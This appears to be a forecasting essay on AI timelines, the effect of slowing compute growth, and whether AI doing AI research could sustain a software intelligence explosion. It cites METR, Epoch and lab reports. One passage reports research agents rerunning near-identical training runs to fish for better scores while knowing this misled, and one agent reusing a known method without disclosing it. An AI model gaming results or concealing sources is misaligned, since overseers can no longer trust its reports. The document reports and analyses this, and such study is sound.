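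*METR Time Horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) caused the faster pace of progress, and predicted that the pace would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. It had not done so by September 2026. If it does, the estimate should start from the seven-month doubling time, and the same slowdown in compute would stretch that to 19 months, instead of the 11 months estimated from the faster pace.

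The error could also go the other way. If models can learn most of the skills for year-long projects from month-long ones, each further OOM of effective compute would lengthen the horizon more than the last. The AI Futures Project, in *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), says that people disagree strongly about this and that the answer can change a forecast enormously. Partly for that reason, its forecasters now rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers, which they expect to follow a simpler trend.

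### Erdil's multi-decade case

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Erdil started from revenue because it is harder to misread than impressive demonstrations. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and assumed AI would bring in that much once it could do all of that work. Nvidia sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024, so its revenue would need to double seven or eight times, which would take seven or eight years at the recent pace. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then at most twice in the next 25 years, after inflation. Erdil thought it plausible that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling.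 In that case, if the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years.

His other reasons concern compute. He expected AI research to need experiments and data as well as more thinking. He therefore gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more compute. He also expected AI to need about as much computing power as all human brains combined before its work mattered more than people's. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, that is roughly 10^25 operations a second.

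The world may reach that threshold before his median date. It had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or some 2 × 10^22 operations a second, and reaching the threshold would take about 500 times as much. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would get there in late 2032. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year after 2028, it would take until 2037. Both estimates are a little early, because labs use many of those chips for training.

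The evidence since then is mixed. AI labs' revenue growth has sped up, though he expected it to slow. According to 80,000 Hours, revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold yearly rate in 2026 up to September. Even if it only tripled each year from about $100 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in under five years. But growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed since 2023, as he would have expected. He also saw no reason for revenue per chip to rise much from about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and it apparently hasn't. Nearly $200 billion in revenue spread over the chips in use during 2026 comes to between $4,000 and $10,000 per H100-equivalent.

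His view of research has held up less well. He expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic saw one long before that point. That acceleration is still far short of the tenfold jump he gave a 10% chance.

Erdil doesn't seem to have published a new estimate. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters including Erdil, and found that everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

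### How gradual would it be?

Progress would stop suddenly only if labs lost access to compute they already have. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* examines such a case with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model. In it, a company that lost 90% of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly than one that merely stopped adding chips, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The pace would first drop tenfold, because training would add only a tenth as much each month. It would then partly recover as better methods got more from each remaining operation.

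A complete freeze in compute would have milder effects at first but would still slow progress severely over time. If each gain in efficiency makes the next proportionally harder, ten years of research with no growth in compute would raise effective compute only about as much as the present trend does in 14 months.

The usual forecast is much less drastic than a freeze, because factories keep making chips, existing chips keep running, and growth slows only gradually as lead times lengthen. Even if compute growth dropped overnight from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would take time to slow. Whitfill and his coauthors leave out this lag for simplicity, but the table includes it, using the same assumption about research as for the freeze.

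| Time since compute slowed | Yearly growth in efficiency | Doubling time of the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before | 3-fold | 4 months |
| Just after | 3-fold | 6 months |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 8 months |
| 2 years | 1.8-fold | 9 months |
| 5 years | 1.6-fold | 10 months |

If compute growth slowed this way at the end of 2028, AI would not reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one working year until the summer of 2030, compared with late 2029 on the present trend. For tasks that take ten working years, it would reach that rate in spring 2033 instead of at the end of 2030.

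People might not notice the change for a while. A year into the slowdown, the horizon would have grown a little over threefold instead of eightfold. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, wide enough to hide that difference.

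## Could AI doing AI research replace the gains that run out?

Slower growth in compute would make labs depend more on better ideas, at about the time they run short of people to find them. Aschenbrenner counts the growing research workforce among the one-time gains, and a lab could not find 300,000 more skilled researchers to hire. The main objection to the argument about one-time gains is that once a lab has one AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

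In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base their version of the argument on growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. At first, this growth hardly changes total research effort. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does one, and AI's part grows tenfold each year. The total goes from 101 to 110, then to 200, then to 1,100. Total effort starts growing fast only once AI does most of the research, which is the share effect in reverse.

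MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in subjects like mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research shares traits with both groups, since it happens entirely on computers but its experiments can be very expensive.

### When each improvement pays for the next

If the supply of chips stops growing, a lab can run more AI researchers only by making its software more efficient. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

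In the usual equation for how research produces ideas, the return to research, r, determines whether AI doing AI research could replace the gains that run out. After efficiency doubles, a lab needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort to double it again in the same time.

- If r is 2, it needs 1.4 times as much effort and has twice as much. The next doubling takes only 71% as long.
- If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much effort and still has only twice as much, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

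The table starts with a first doubling that takes six months, and assumes that twice the effort always gets twice as much done.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Fifth | 6 weeks | 6 months | 8 years |
| Tenth | 8 days | 6 months | 256 years |
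| First ten together | 20 months | 5 years | about 500 years |

Above the threshold of 1, each gain speeds up the next, so progress accelerates without any new chips. People call this a software intelligence explosion. Below the threshold, progress fizzles out. No technology could follow the first column forever, because efficiency must have some limit. But ten doublings would be a thousandfold gain, which would take over six years at a threefold gain per year.

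Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the one that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, 0.95, is just below it.

### Experiments need chips

That calculation assumes that more researchers are all a lab needs. But if a lab's AI workforce grows a hundredfold and its number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as many chips for testing ideas. The AI researchers also run on chips, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments.

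Suppose researchers and experiments count equally toward research effort, and the chips for experiments stay fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort only 1.4-fold. A lab with an r of 2, which would otherwise be heading for an explosion, has just enough effort to keep doubling its efficiency every six months. The threshold r for an explosion is 1 divided by the weight of researchers in total research effort, so here it rises from 1 to 2.

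OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of that weight. It asked the company's research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If both losses hurt equally, people count for about 41% of research effort and compute for 59%, which would put the threshold at about 2.4. That is a lot to infer from 101 people's answers to a hypothetical question, and a team can cope without colleagues for three months more easily than for three years. Still, the answers suggest that researchers would miss a given share of their compute more than the same share of their colleagues.

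More efficient algorithms would ease this bottleneck if they also meant that experiments needed less compute. If every doubling of efficiency let a lab run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold would go back to 1. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, or know which ones to skip. Their skill would help less with ideas like the Transformer, whose value shows only in large runs, because a test at that scale takes the same number of operations whoever runs it.

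The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI also warned that the supply of compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. So far, agents have helped researchers run more experiments, but OpenAI was also adding chips during that time.

### Do older estimates make the loop look too strong?

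Past estimates of r may be too high for a lab with a fixed supply of chips, because part of the efficiency gain came from running old inventions on more compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. During an explosion, though, the company couldn't have tripled its compute. The fairer test is to train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 compute budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

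The correction is small because the comparison covers only one year. The methods from both years use the Transformer, so its growing advantage over older designs cancels out, and compute has only tripled since the new ideas appeared. Even if those ideas gained as much from scale as the Transformer seems to, tripling compute would inflate their value by a factor of only 1.36, close to the difference in Davidson's example.

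Even so, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold cuts r by about a quarter. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so a small correction could move r across the threshold if the true value is near it. Davidson is also guessing that companies measure their progress this way. Estimates that span a decade of growing compute need a much larger correction. He asks AI companies to publish the results of the fairer test, which would probably be cheap to run because it only requires training at last year's scale.

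### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway progress. In a September 2026 essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

His reason is that returns diminish at every step. More AI researchers don't produce proportionally more research, more research doesn't produce proportionally better methods, and better methods don't produce proportionally better researchers. Suppose that at each step, doubling the input yields only half a doubling of the output. After three steps, one doubling comes back as an eighth of a doubling, and the loop would have to be eight times stronger to keep going. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how three ordinary losses can combine into a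 shortfall as large as Naam's. A loop that weak would still add about 14% more progress in total, because each gain would bring another eighth, then an eighth of that, and so on.

Naam also argues that AI is much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that they complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes on research tasks over the first seven months of 2026. METR estimated a horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

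Changes in the tasks researchers assign may have skewed the 15-minute figure. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which can hold the success rate down. OpenAI warns that its staff may have done this. More recent figures show rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

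These success rates are also better evidence of when AI could take over research than of what would happen afterwards, which depends on r. If r is 0.95 and researchers account for half of research effort, the loop has a strength of about 0.48 and would need to be roughly twice as strong to sustain itself. If r is reduced by a quarter for scale-dependence, the loop would need to be nearly three times as strong. In both cases the loop is too weak, as Naam argues, but by much less than he estimates. Naam himself says the field needs better data. Smith is agnostic about the argument and thinks it may matter less than it seems, because he expects AI in 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

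### Giving agents a whole research question

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, and agents have become very good at this. For example, automated search has beaten the human record in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up some training code, and that Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Two studies from 2026 instead tested whether agents could do a research project from beginning to end.

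*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

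Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% to account for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods in Sol's training data. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, although their notes show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab that ran thousands of such agents would need someone to check all their results, and would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

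Knowing the right idea wasn't enough for the agents to succeed. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also failed to match SDPO, although their training data probably included the paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. These results cover only one invention, so they don't show how agents would do on others. Owen and Bye think the models would have done far worse a year earlier.

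In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

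They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and some of their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the lack of a result as a finding. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

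The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so they could get good criticism but didn't know how to use it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and they might have favoured their own approach. Such bias probably doesn't explain scores this low, and Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models have come out since. The study is good evidence that engineering skill doesn't automatically bring research judgement, but it can't show how long judgement will lag behind.

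### Eight times the code

The labs' own figures look much more optimistic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Even if every line were as good as before, research wouldn't go eight times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. A project then takes

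0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56

of the time it used to, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. With infinitely fast coding, the limit would be 2. The rest of the time goes on things like choosing problems, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this reasoning also limits how much code researchers write. If every project needs a fixed amount, researchers who finish 1.8 times as many projects write only 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so they must have used the extra code for something else, such as testing ideas they would once have skipped. In a standard economic model where code and everything else matter equally, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have made researchers at Anthropic more than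 twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post described a less impressive result, in which people use the extra code to test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Staff give even larger numbers when asked how much AI helps them. In April 2026 a claim circulated that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges this very unlikely if taken literally, since AI would have to be as useful as having all technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

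METR puts little weight on such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, objected to its sample size and wording, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It considers the October figures very weak evidence too, because staff gave them with little thought in informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If people counted for about 40% of research effort, making all of them 12 times as productive would raise the total only about 2.8-fold.

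OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents' daily output per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days over the period OpenAI tracked. Yet leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although the versions and periods differ, and some of the agents' work may not show up until later models.

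The agents also help more with some tasks than others. They succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. People came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the researchers involved, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

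### The doubled pace at Anthropic

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This finding matters more than the earlier figures because METR tried to measure the results of research instead of the amount of work. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold.

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the investigation. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic staff and saw data on algorithmic efficiency,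 headcount and training compute.

The doubling is less certain than it sounded in the headlines. METR got a lower figure, 1.4-fold, when it included other developers' models, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case the true acceleration could be smaller, or Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

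Anthropic may have understated the effect in public. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

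METR's result is compatible with the two failed research tests, because a researcher with good judgement can get a great deal out of an agent that does all the engineering but has no judgement. The failed tests are evidence only against the idea that a lab could run without the researcher.

### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining loop

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above the threshold, because part of the acceleration could itself be a one-time gain. That part may come from AI doing a larger share of the research, and the share can't go above 100%.

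We can estimate the effect of such a gain with the equation for ideas. If r is 0.95 and research effort doubles once, then goes back to its old growth rate, progress speeds up for a while, then slows to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. Efficiency ends up 2^0.95, or 1.93, times as high as it would have been. If efficiency normally grows threefold a year, that is a permanent lead of about seven months. A tenfold jump in effort would give a lead of about two years.

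In a self-sustaining loop, the pace of progress would keep rising even if a lab stopped adding chips. No lab has tried stopping, and Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period METR studied. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, so further acceleration remains possible.

No one has shown the fully automated research that such a loop requires, either. In the nearest public example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder. For a strong model, improving a weaker one is much easier than designing its own successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

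That could change before compute growth slows. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Extrapolating from tasks that AI already does well could easily overestimate how soon it will have the judgement that agents lacked in the tests by Epoch and Kirgis.

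If either date is roughly right, labs would get automated researchers just as growth in chips begins to slow. A loop below the threshold couldn't replace that growth indefinitely. But automation might multiply research effort tenfold or more, and the resulting two-year lead in algorithms would be enough to reach AGI if little more progress were needed.
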